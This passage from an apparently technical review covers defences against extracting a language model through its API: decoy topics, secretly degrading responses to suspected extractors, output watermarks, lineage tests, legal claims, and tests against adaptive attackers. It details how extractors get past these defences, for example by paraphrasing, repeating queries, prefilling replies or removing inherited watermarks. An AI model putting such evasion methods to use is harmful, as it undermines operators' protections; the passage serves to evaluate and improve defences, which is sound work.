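In a medical test with 200 queries, about 90% of those sent after detection went to decoys. The drop in agreement is small for that many wasted queries, perhaps because the student model already had much of the knowledge or learned it from its first few queries.

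The effect also depends on how the extractor chooses questions. When the extractor wrote questions like those in the benchmark, without following up on replies, agreement fell by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Someone distilling coding ability from a prepared list of problems would probably ignore the decoys too. An extractor sending millions of queries would also get through 1,500 topics quickly.

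### A wrongly flagged student

Dai and Dong report no false alarms at their chosen threshold, but their own formula gives reason for caution. It scores the nth question in a session as

s = 0.20 + 0.15 · L + 0.15 · K + min(0.35, 0.7 · n / 500)

L is 1 if the question has at least eight tokens, and K is 1 if it contains a word such as "define", "explain" or "which". The 500 is the total number of queries the extractor makes, which a real operator would have to guess. The system starts adding decoys when s exceeds 0.6.

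Suppose a medical student revising for an exam asks one long "explain" question after another. Each scores 0.50 before accounting for session length, so the student crosses the threshold at the 72nd question. Someone who asks long questions without any of the listed words crosses it at the 179th.

The researchers found no false alarms in 500 simulated honest sessions, but each session had only 50 questions, so no score could exceed 0.57. They also found none when they tested an exam-preparation user with 100 questions, which is possible only if none of the last 29 questions was long and also contained a listed word. The formula also doesn't match the reported detection of extractors at the fifth query, since a score can't exceed 0.51 by then. The tested detector may therefore have differed from the published one.

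From the 72nd question on, the student still gets correct medical answers, but a reply about heart failure might end by recommending the theory of bodily fluids for more context. The student has no reason to distrust this, asks about it, and gets a true but useless answer that leads to three more topics. The student loses some revision time, pays for the extra text and may think the theory is relevant to heart failure.

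If the student is using a hospital's teaching app, the hospital is the API customer. All of the app's users may share one account, so their combined questions could reach the threshold within minutes. Everyone using the app would then see the odd recommendations, and the hospital would probably blame the model. An operator might also mistake the student's interest in decoys for further evidence of extraction. Some honest people can encounter decoys without being flagged, because the system gives its stored answer to anyone who asks about a decoy topic, as a historian of medicine may well do.

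Other alterations would do the student more harm. Trace rewriting would make the explanations harder to follow, and deliberate errors could lower the student's exam mark. An open refusal is also annoying, especially if the operator charges for it, but the student would know at once that something had gone wrong and could rephrase the question or complain.

### Honesty and disclosure

Whether an operator may mislead paying users depends partly on what the operator changes in the response. A summary labelled as a summary is honest, even if it omits most of the reasoning. An obscure explanation can be accurate, but the customer is paying for something the operator has deliberately made worse. Removing the model's expressions of doubt makes it seem more confident than it is, and presenting a wrong answer as the model's best effort is deception.

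Knowledge Trap is a less obvious case. Dai and Dong defend it by arguing that the decoys are factually correct and legitimate users get unmodified responses. But the added sentence also claims that the decoy is related to the customer's question, and the system fills in that claim from a template without checking it.

Operators are most tempted to secretly alter a suspect's responses when the evidence is too weak for a ban, which is also when the suspect is most likely to be innocent. An innocent customer who doesn't know about the alteration can't appeal, and may act on a false explanation. The best argument for misleading suspects is that they have broken the terms of service and have little claim to good training data. The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI also supports this approach. The argument is reasonable for proven extractors, but an operator can usually ban them instead.

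Disclosure weakens some defences more than others. If the operator rewrites everyone's traces and labels them as rewritten, an extractor learns almost nothing from the label about which accounts are under suspicion, and still lacks the steps that were removed. Disclosure weakens deliberate errors more, because an extractor who knows about them can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Decoys would be almost useless if each one were labelled.

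If a provider alters responses only for flagged accounts, notifying the affected customers would also alert extractors, who could then switch to other accounts. A general notice in the terms of service reveals much less, since it doesn't identify the accounts or the altered text. It may also deter some extractors, because they could no longer trust the responses they collect. But it gives a wrongly flagged customer little help, because few people would connect an odd sentence about bodily fluids, for example, with a clause in the terms.

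An operator that still wants to alter the responses it sends to suspected extractors could limit the harm by never changing final answers, code or safety information, and by having a person review each account within a day or two. If the reviewer clears the customer, the operator should explain what happened, identify the altered responses and refund the customer for them. This explanation would not help an extractor, except perhaps one who had fooled the reviewer.

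## Marking outputs so that copying can be shown later

A watermark can leave a trace in the student model, though it doesn't stop extraction. The operator can look for that trace months later to support a claim that someone trained on the deployed model's outputs.

### Counting green tokens

The best-known watermark works on single tokens. Before drawing each token, the inference software uses a secret key and the tokens just before that position to choose part of the vocabulary as a green list. It then adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and samples as usual (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*).

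Suppose the list covers half the vocabulary, δ is 0.5, and the green tokens together start with a 50% chance. The bonus multiplies their weight by e^0.5, or about 1.65, so their chance rises to 62%. If every position were like this, a 400-token reply would contain about 248 green tokens instead of 200. The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds each list, counts the green tokens and calculates

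z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where G is the count, T is the length of the text and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the list. Here z is 48 / 10 = 4.8, which unmarked text would reach about once in 1.3 million replies.

Real text gives a weaker signal, because at many positions only one token makes sense and the bonus changes nothing. If this happens at half the positions, the expected count falls to 224 and z falls to 2.4, a score that about one in 120 unmarked replies would also reach. Computer code and short factual answers are hard to mark for this reason.

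A bigger bonus strengthens the mark but makes the model choose worse tokens. When Ma and colleagues used a bonus of δ = 2 and a list covering a quarter of the vocabulary, their teacher model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 88.8% to 71.2%.

### Marking the draw instead of the probabilities

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, avoid most of this loss by leaving the probabilities alone and replacing the random draw. For each candidate token, the key and the three preceding tokens produce a number R between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of

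R^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and their numbers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, the values are about 0.31, 0.48 and 0.03, so the second token wins. Averaged over all possible keys, each token wins exactly as often as its probability says it should. The detector recomputes R for every token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R), which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. The winning token in this example contributes 1.6.

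TextSeal switches at random between two keys, because with only one, the same prompt would always get the same reply. The method adds about 0.07 milliseconds per token, at most 0.3% of the generation time. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages and had no preference in 79% of them. They preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times.

Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the mark. The score on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, fell from 97.0% to 93.3%, which is the only result that might worry an operator. In the programs that failed only with the mark, the model had left out a line that imports a standard component. Sander and colleagues attribute such differences to chance variation between runs, but the gap was the same size at a second temperature. An operator that sells coding help should therefore repeat the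 test on its own model.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report in *TextSeal2* that a newer version detects 8 to 22 percentage points more short answers (100 tokens) at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also keeps its signal when a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject, a common way to speed up generation.

### What the student inherits

To show copying, the operator has to find the mark in text that the student wrote, rather than in the teacher's own text. If green tokens follow "the" more often than they normally would in the training data, the student learns to prefer them too. Researchers call this inheritance "radioactivity".

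Pan and colleagues tested how well it works by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama student on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs. They tried the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. The table gives the p-value for a million tokens of the student's writing, which is the probability that a model not trained on marked text would show a signal at least this strong.

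| Preceding tokens used to place the mark | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 10^−25,000 | below 10^−4,000 |
| 1 | below 10^−2,500 | below 10^−880 |
| 2 | about 10^−23 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If the list doesn't depend on any preceding tokens, the student has only one list to learn. If it depends on one preceding token, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 lists, and the student sees the common ones often. If it depends on three, there are about 33 trillion lists, and the student rarely sees the same one twice. But a single fixed list is also the easiest for an outsider to work out, so an operator can't choose the simplest mark by default.

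TextSeal's main tests use three preceding tokens, the setting at which both of these marks disappeared from the student. Sander and colleagues report that students inherit their mark, but an operator should still train a test student at the exact setting it plans to deploy, since a mark that is easy to detect in the teacher's replies may be undetectable in a student's.

The amount of marked training data probably matters too. Ma and colleagues trained students on a few thousand mathematics traces and found the green-list mark in a Qwen student but in neither of their Llama students. A small, well-chosen extraction may therefore leave little evidence of this kind.

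Mixing training text from different sources weakens the watermark signal even when nobody is trying to hide it. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with a green-list watermark and one with SynthID-Text. The green-list p-value rose from about 10^−28 to 10^−8, and the SynthID-Text p-value rose from about 10^−10 to 0.003. They also found that an extractor can deliberately remove an inherited watermark without making the student noticeably worse.

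### Testing a suspect

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple formula for the test. The operator gives the suspect model n pieces of text, each with a different ending, and measures g, the average chance that its next token is green. A cautious p-value is then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If half the vocabulary is green and the suspect picks green tokens 52% of the time, 1,000 texts give a p-value of 0.45, which is too high to be evidence of copying, while 10,000 texts give 0.0003. If the suspect's weights are public, the operator can read the exact token probabilities. Otherwise, the operator has to sample one token per text and count the green ones, which works through an ordinary API but gives a noisier estimate of the green-token rate g.

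Xu and colleagues also adapt antidistillation sampling to make the mark easier to inherit. A proxy student with probabilities q scores each token as

q(i) · (1 − L) if the token is green, and −q(i) · L if it is red

where L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens 50% and 10% and a red one 40%. Their scores are 0.20, 0.04 and −0.24. An ordinary green-list watermark would give both green tokens the same bonus, but this one concentrates on the token that a student is likely to write anyway.

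At equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01 with this method and 0.09 with the ordinary green list. Neither would justify an accusation, since an operator that tested 100 innocent models at the 0.01 level would expect one false match. However, if the excess stays the same, doubling the number of test texts squares the p-value, so 0.01 would become 0.0001. The stronger mark requires the operator to run the proxy for every token it serves.

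### ModelShield, for a firm that rents its model

Token watermarks require control of decoding. *ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) needs only a system instruction, so a firm that rents its model can use it too. The instruction tells the model to work some special words into its reply and to list the ones it chose. The firm removes the list, stores the words with the prompt and the reply, and sends the customer only the reply.

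If the firm later suspects a user of copying its model, it sends that user's old prompts to the suspect model and looks for the stored words in the new replies. Each reply's score is the share of its length that these words take up. The test averages the scores of the top 1% of replies, using at least 100 replies, and checks whether the average is significantly above 0.11. Human text scored no higher than 0.10, even when the researchers counted every marker word from every prompt.

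With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and 4,000 marked replies, the quicker of two tests gave a p-value below 10^−9 for all three students tested. The more detailed test, which needs the suspect's base model for comparison, made no errors in ten repetitions. When a student trained on only 400 of the marked replies, the quicker test's p-value rose to about 0.01.

Marking the answers lowered their quality only slightly. They matched human reference answers about as closely as before, and marker words made up between 1.3% and 3.3% of the text. Some of the marker words are odd. In one published example, an answer about autumn television says that new shows create "a lot of nuzz and excitement". Very short answers often carry no mark. In replies of up to five tokens, the four models tested included one between 24% and 74% of the time.

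ModelShield's main weakness is that the firm has to know which prompts the suspect sent. That requirement is reasonable for a known customer, but much harder to meet when an extractor has spread its prompts over thousands of fake accounts or bought transcripts from somebody else. The firm also has to keep customers' prompts and replies, perhaps for years. The innocent models in the tests were the students' own base models and copies trained on unmarked GPT-3.5 replies. A strong model from another company might use many of the same words because they suit the question.

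### Planting a phrase

Ma and colleagues also use their trace rewriter to plant a secret phrase of the form "trigger = target" in 10% of traces while keeping the reasoning intact. Their main example is "x137 = 666". To test a suspect model, the operator prompts it with "x137 =" and checks whether it outputs 666.

The table compares this mark with four earlier ones, using up to 20 test prompts. The last column shows how often each test flagged the same three models before any distillation.

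| Mark | Teacher's accuracy | Found in Llama 8B | Found in Llama 3B | Found in Qwen 1.5B | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by rewriting | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Planted by direct insertion | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 0–2% |
| Green list | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0–1% |
| Wave pattern in probabilities | 69.0% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 7–16% |
| Synonym choice | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |

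With only five prompts, the test still found the rewritten phrase in at least 98% of trials on two student models, but in 55% on the 3-billion-parameter Llama. So few prompts can be enough because a model that wasn't trained on the marked outputs is unlikely to complete an arbitrary string in a particular way. The few false alarms may occur because 666 is a famous number. A random six-digit number would be a safer target.

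Here too, the teacher's accuracy rose because the rewriter was a much larger model. Rewriting a tenth of the replies could not have raised it this much, because the teacher originally got only 11% of answers wrong. Ma and colleagues may therefore have measured accuracy with every reply rewritten.

The marking phrase has to appear in text that customers receive. A customer who asks about the price of four books and finds "x137 = 666" in the working will at best ignore it. Somebody checking the reasoning may waste time looking for x137, and a program that reads the trace could treat the line as data. Ma and colleagues don't report how readable the marked traces are. In practice, the operator can use each phrase only once, because after it appears in a public accusation anyone can search for it and delete it. It would make sense to plant several phrases and reveal one at a time.

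### Lineage tests

A lineage test looks for similarities between two models and doesn't require a watermark in their outputs. An operator can therefore use one on models that were copied from its own before it added a watermark, without changing the replies customers receive.

*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with two tests. The first sends both models a secret set of prompts about safety and reasoning, turns the replies into embeddings and measures how close they are. The second asks both models multiple-choice questions from many subjects and counts how often their answers differ. Shared mistakes are especially informative in the second test, because good models will agree on most of the right answers anyway.

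Yan and colleagues tried the test on models that other people had made by fine-tuning, compressing or preference-tuning four open models. They measured how reliably it ranked these derivatives as closer to their originals than unrelated models were, with 1.00 being perfect and 0.50 being chance. Five of six Llama derivatives scored 1.00 and the sixth scored 0.88. The multiple-choice questions accounted for most of this performance, since the reply comparison alone scored between 0.29 and 0.71 on the same six.

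These derivatives all started from the original's weights, but a student usually starts from another developer's. If an extractor fine-tunes a Qwen model on Claude's replies, DuFFin would probably identify the result as a relative of Qwen, which is correct but doesn't help Anthropic. Lineage tests are therefore much better suited to detecting stolen or relabelled weights than extraction through an API.

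### How an innocent developer could fail

Independent models can resemble each other because they train on much of the same public text and on similar tasks, and because their developers target the same benchmarks. A good ranking score doesn't show how often two unrelated models will look alike. An operator would have to measure that by running the test on many models whose history it knows, including recent ones from several companies, and then set its threshold from the most similar unrelated pair.

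The test for the synonym mark flagged nearly all the unmarked models, probably because it assumed that they would choose each favoured word one time in three, when real models prefer some synonyms to others. The green-list test is less prone to this error because a random key determines which tokens count, but only if the operator fixed the key in advance. Someone who tries 1,000 keys on any model and reports the best result will get a p-value of about 0.001. An operator could show that it hadn't done this by depositing a sealed copy of the key with a third party before it starts marking.

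Even a genuine mark doesn't show who queried the model. Customers publish marked replies on websites, in code and in public datasets, and another developer may collect them without knowing their source. According to *DITTO* (2025), even a small fraction of marked training text can leave a detectable signal, and someone whose model has inherited a mark can use it to imitate the original. This sensitivity makes watermarks useful, but it also makes accidental matches more likely.

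A student model can also pass the mark on to its own students. This could happen often, since companies commonly distill each other's models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

A strong signal is more consistent with deliberate collection than a faint one, but no agreed threshold exists for treating a signal as evidence of deliberate collection. The operator could estimate one by training test student models on different proportions of marked text. Before going public, the operator should also ask the suspected developer for an explanation, since the developer may have a licence or be able to name the dataset that contained the marked text.

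### What a match could support in law

In US law, a match supports some claims much better than others. Sokhansanj rules out copyright, because distillation doesn't copy the model's code and an AI system can't be the author of its outputs. Patents fit poorly too, since training on replies doesn't by itself use a patented method. The closest trade secret precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*. An appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, but that case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

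Breach of contract is a more natural claim. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Pan and colleagues, forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and an inherited mark is direct evidence of training on outputs. The operator still has to show that the developer agreed to those terms. Someone who bought transcripts from a reseller or found the replies on a public website may never have agreed to them.

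Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, depends on how somebody got access. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a service's terms is generally not enough to violate it. Sokhansanj thinks a claim is more promising if the extractor used false accounts or proxies to return after the operator had cut it off. A watermark can't show this kind of access, so the operator also needs sign-up records, payment details and the dates of bans. The watermark helps to show what the extractor did with the replies.

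It is unclear how much weight a court would give to a p-value, but the operator can at least make its test easy to check. It should record the suspect model's version, every prompt and every reply, because the developer can replace the model at any time. It should also have an independent expert repeat the test and run it on several models known not to be copies. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the developer may block the operator's accounts or forbid such testing in its terms of service. A court could order access to the weights or the training data, which would provide far stronger evidence than any statistical test. Persuading a judge to order that access may be the most valuable use of a watermark.

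Using different marks for different customers could help connect a suspect model to the accounts used to train it. An operator might plant one phrase in replies to one group of accounts and another phrase in replies to a second group. The phrase that the suspect model completes would then indicate which group's replies it was trained on. The groups can't be too small. The average account in the February campaigns made about 700 exchanges, so marking a tenth of them would give the student model only 70 copies of a phrase, while Ma and colleagues' student models were trained on several hundred. One phrase for each network of linked accounts is therefore more realistic than one for each account.

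## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Most of the student scores so far come from a simple extractor who asks each question once, trains on the replies and then stops. A real extractor can notice that the replies are poor and adapt. An operator should therefore test a defence first against the simple extractor and then against an adaptive attacker, who knows or suspects that a defence exists and changes how they collect replies or train the student in response.

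### A matched test

The basic test compares two students that differ only in the replies they trained on. The operator fixes a list of prompts and sets aside separate problems for scoring. It collects replies to every prompt with the defence off, and again with it on. It then trains two copies of the same starting model, one on each set of replies, with identical settings. It repeats the training with different random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

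The operator also needs the student's score before distillation. If B is that score, C the score after training on ordinary (clean) replies and P the score after training on protected ones, the defence removes this share of what the extractor would have gained:

(C − P) / (C − B)

In an invented example, a student model scores 40 before distillation, 60 after training on ordinary replies and 45 after training on protected ones, while the teacher's score falls from 90 to 87 with the defence in place. The defence removes 15 points of the student's 20-point gain and lowers the teacher's score by three, which looks like a good trade-off.

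The operator then repeats the test with a stronger attacker. Suppose the extractor trains the student further, and the protected student rises from 45 back to 59. Whether the defence has failed depends on how the other two students do after the same further training. The table gives three possible results, also invented.

| Student | After distillation | Further training, case A | Case B | Case C |
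|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | 40 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| Ordinary replies | 60 | 61 | 74 | 60 |
| Protected replies | 45 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

In case A the defence has mostly failed, because it now removes only 2 of 11 points. In case B it still removes 15 of 24. In case C the extractor gained almost nothing by copying the teacher, so the test can't show much about the defence.

An operator who counts only correct answers can easily underestimate how much a defence degrades the teacher. Trace rewriting, for example, raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K while the student's fell to 8.6%. But Allouah and colleagues found that in the rewritten GSM8K training traces released by Ma and colleagues, the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to two, and 72% of the traces had at most five words. This probably explains why those students did about as badly as one trained on final answers alone.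 It also means that a customer who wanted to see the working would usually have got none.

### What to assume about the attacker

The term "stronger attacker" is vague, so two teams can reach opposite verdicts on the same defence by assuming different attackers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every test state a query budget, a data budget and an interface profile. The query budget is the number of calls the attacker can make to the API, and the data budget is the number of different prompts the attacker has. The interface profile describes what the API accepts, what it does to a reply before returning it, and what it returns.

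Earlier studies usually treated the prompt budget and the call budget as one by sending each prompt once. But good prompts take effort to write, while each call costs the same, so an extractor may well have a budget for many more calls than prompts.

Libon and colleagues tried this on antidistillation sampling, using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, 3-billion-parameter student and 5,231 GSM8K problems as the original study. They focused on defence strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. In the original study, the strongest of these settings had made the student score lower than it did before distillation.

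That result did not hold when the researchers removed repetitive text from the replies before training. The student then finished above its undistilled score at every strength in this range, and the change required no extra queries or knowledge of the defence. With twice as many calls as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest strengths. Some APIs also let a customer write the opening of the model's reply, and allowing this added about five more points. With a large enough query budget, the defence had almost no effect at any strength in the range.

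The last of these is the easiest for an operator to fix. Anthropic removed the feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offers it.

The right query budget for a test is partly a matter of judgement, but the defence itself suggests a minimum. If a defence makes some answers wrong, honest customers will ask again, and an extractor can do the same. Libon and colleagues call the result the matched-utility budget:

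query budget = data budget × average number of calls an honest user needs for a correct answer

If every prompt had an independent 70% chance of a correct answer, the attacker would need an average of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, calls per correct answer, which would justify about 7,500 calls for 5,231 prompts. Real failures cluster on hard prompts, so the true average is higher. A defence that damages the teacher more therefore justifies allowing the attacker more calls in the test. At the stronger settings, this call budget alone brought the student nearly back to normal.

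However, the researchers had an answer key, so they knew which replies were wrong. An attacker collecting legal advice or essays has no such key, so asking again would help less.

Libon and colleagues also recommend setting budgets by what an attacker could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, and repeating the test whenever the API changes. They warn that a defence which fails under a slightly different interface is worse than none because it creates a false sense of security. That's true if the operator or a regulator relaxes other measures as a result, but otherwise the defence only wastes money.

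### Students that choose what to learn from

An attacker can also adapt after collecting the replies, without sending any more queries. *The Distillation Game*, which Allouah and colleagues published in May 2026, treats this as a contest between two players. The operator picks the distribution of replies to release, R, and the student then picks which of them to emphasise, giving an effective training distribution S. If v(x, y) is how much a reply y to prompt x helps the student, the value of the game is

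min over R of [ max over S of the average of v(x, y) ]

R may differ from the undefended teacher by at most ε in KL divergence, and S may differ from R by at most ρ. When ρ is zero, the student is passive and trains on all released replies equally. As ρ grows, the student can concentrate more on the replies it learns most from, but it can't use replies the operator never released.

The operator's best strategy leads to the defence that the paper proposes, Product-of-Experts sampling (the blend of the teacher with a weaker model). The student's best strategy is to give more weight to the valuable replies it did receive, which makes for a tougher test:

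| Sampling | GSM8K, passive student | GSM8K, adaptive student | MATH, passive student | MATH, adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 56.7% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| Antidistillation | 34% | 51.5% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Product-of-Experts | 39% | 49.5% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

Emphasis made no difference to students of the undefended teacher, so it doesn't improve training in general. Against antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, the adaptive student kept about 91% of the usual gain from distillation, compared with 59% for the passive student. Against the adaptive student, the defence lowers the teacher's accuracy and the student's by five points each.

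Antidistillation sampling leads the blend by five points against a passive student, but it loses that lead against an adaptive one. The blend is then two points ahead, which is within the variation between runs. Because the blend also generates replies much faster, an operator who tests only passive students might choose the slower defence for a benefit that disappears when the attacker adapts.

Discarding garbled traces explains only a small part of the recovery. In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues removed traces that contained repeated tokens or characters from an unexpected script before training a passive student. Filtering improved the student by 2.6 points against antidistillation sampling and 5.5 against the blend. The adaptive student, trained on all the traces, beat those filtered students by 15.7 and 12.7 points, respectively.

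They also found that changing a defence after testing it can sharply reduce the teacher's accuracy. When they replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and kept the same antidistillation strength, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. They had to halve the strength to bring it back to 82%. An operator who changes the proxy therefore needs to retest the teacher as well as the student.

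The adaptive scores are a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because the student in these tests never chose its prompts, repeated a query or edited a trace. Libon and colleagues show that such options can matter a good deal.

### After reinforcement learning

Companies that build strong reasoning models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues argued that tests which stop after distillation, including Anthropic's own, therefore assume an unrealistic attacker.

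They first checked whether an extractor would want both kinds of training. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500 with no defence.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

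Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best each time. Reinforcement learning can reward only solutions that the student sometimes finds by itself. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success to learn from. If distillation raises the rate to one in 20, the chance is 96%. Distillation on the copied replies therefore only needs to make the student succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it succeed reliably. A defence may achieve little if it weakens students but still leaves them occasionally right.

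The researchers tested this with antidistillation sampling at several strengths. They distilled a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, then trained both students with the same reinforcement learning. The first column shows how much accuracy the teacher lost, as a share of its normal score.

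| Teacher's relative loss | Qwen student, before | Qwen student, after | Llama student, before | Llama student, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| No defence | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | n/a | n/a |

At the 30% setting, the defence lowered the Qwen student's score by more than seven points, and reinforcement learning then removed the whole difference. But this is close to case C in the invented example. After reinforcement learning, the student of the undefended teacher was only 0.3 points ahead of one that had never been distilled, so there was little benefit from copying left for a defence to prevent.

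The Llama student gained more from distillation, keeping a 3.6-point benefit even after reinforcement learning, and the losses caused by the defence also persisted. Both students trained on defended outputs finished about six points behind the one trained on undefended outputs, and below the student trained without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can be effective in some cases, though they suspect these students simply had a worse teacher.

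The paper's stronger objection is that the defence makes the teacher less accurate. Few operators would give up a tenth of their model's accuracy, and at milder settings, which reduce the teacher's accuracy less, the defence did not hurt the Llama student even before reinforcement learning. I trust this argument more than the title's claim that defences "easily break", which the Llama result contradicts.

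Their results on reasoning summaries are more worrying because companies rely on summaries. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter Llama student from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, once on full traces and once on approximate traces rebuilt from summaries. After reinforcement learning, the student's average score on the two harder benchmarks was 21.5% with full traces, 21.8% with rebuilt traces and 16.1% with no distillation. A control without the summaries gave no gain on hard problems, so the useful information came from the summaries.

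On GSM8K, which is easier, a model trained on the rebuilt traces scored 36.7%, compared with 48.7% for one trained on full traces and 40.7% without distillation. A second round of both kinds of training, on harder problems, closed the gap between rebuilt and full traces on GSM8K. The overall averages were then 31.0% for rebuilt traces and 32.3% for full traces, so full traces may keep a small advantage.

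Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini gave similar results. Summaries from Gemini Flash 3.6 also helped the student, though there were no full traces to compare them with. OpenAI's own comparison, on coding and security work, suggests the opposite. Until someone runs the same test on both kinds of task, an operator shouldn't assume that summarising a model's traces protects the abilities they show.

### Six attacks and ten defences

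A defence can also fail because the extractor trains in a way the defender didn't expect, even if the extractor isn't trying to evade the defence. The lifecycle benchmark that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 covers six extraction methods, ten defences and two ways of rewriting protected replies. It compares all six methods with no defence in place, but tests defences that alter or mark replies against only three of them, and detectors against only two.

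The undefended comparison used a Llama teacher with 70 billion parameters, a student with 8 billion, and 1,000 queries. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks. Similarity measures how close the student's replies are to the teacher's, where zero is roughly the score for unrelated sentences. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
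|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's replies | 61.1% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| SODA | Preferences for the teacher's replies over its own | 61.1% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Model Leeching | Short answers taken from the replies | 61.1% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| QEDKS | Replies to generated and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| LoRD | The teacher's replies and its own attempts | 57.4% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GAD | A second model that tells the two apart | 55.8% | 0.15 | 0.56 |

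Model Leeching matched the best accuracy with replies that hardly resembled the teacher's. An operator who measured only resemblance would have missed it.

More queries didn't reliably help the extractor. SeqKD scored 60.7% with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, while its repetition nearly quadrupled. The researchers kept the training settings fixed across query budgets, which a real extractor wouldn't do. The flat scores also suggest that the student already had most of these abilities, but the benchmark doesn't report its accuracy before extraction.

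Liu and colleagues tested the defences with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, again using 1,000 queries. The table shows how many points each defence added to or subtracted from the student's accuracy.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

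Antidistillation sampling clearly hurt QEDKS but barely affected the other two. Trace rewriting lowered all three scores by less than a point each, which could be chance because the benchmark used only one extraction seed. These effects are much smaller than the drops of 20 points or more in some of the original papers. The benchmark also doesn't report how the defences affected the teacher, so readers can't judge whether even these small effects justified any loss in the teacher's performance.

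Liu and colleagues think the attacks respond differently because they use the replies differently. A simpler possible explanation is that the SeqKD student trained too little on the replies to be harmed much by them. By the published settings, it received about 31 small updates, while the QEDKS student received about 125 at ten times the learning rate.

The lineage test supports this reading. On DuFFin's multiple-choice questions, the SeqKD student agreed with the teacher 25.2% of the time, the SODA student 25.4% and the untouched 7-billion-parameter model 27.8%, so the two students showed no sign of having picked up the teacher's choices. QEDKS reached 46.7%, but two unrelated controls scored higher. Overall, DuFFin ranked extracted models below innocent ones more often than above them.

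The three watermarks also failed. Antidistillation fingerprinting left no usable signal in any of the three students. GINSEW scores were close to zero with and without marking. The third, a green-list watermark, was absent too, which is unsurprising because the students had only 1,000 replies to learn from and the watermark placed its marks using a four-token context. Pan and colleagues had already found that students stop inheriting such marks when the context reaches three tokens.

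The green-list test gave a p-value of about 0.00000003 for the QEDKS student trained on marked replies, and almost exactly the same value for the one trained on unmarked replies. The watermark therefore had nothing to do with the score, but an operator who tested only the first student would have seen overwhelming evidence of a watermark and might have accused a competitor because of it. Every watermark test needs a matched student trained on unmarked replies as a control.

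The researchers also had software paraphrase the protected replies, or translate them into French and back, before training a SeqKD student. The green-list p-value, which at 0.31 was already no evidence of copying, rose to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after translation. The student's similarity to the teacher fell from 0.38 to 0.17 after paraphrasing and 0.09 after translation. Its accuracy fell by two points with paraphrasing and more than nine with translation, so an extractor who cares only about accuracy might accept paraphrasing.

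### Defending batches of queries

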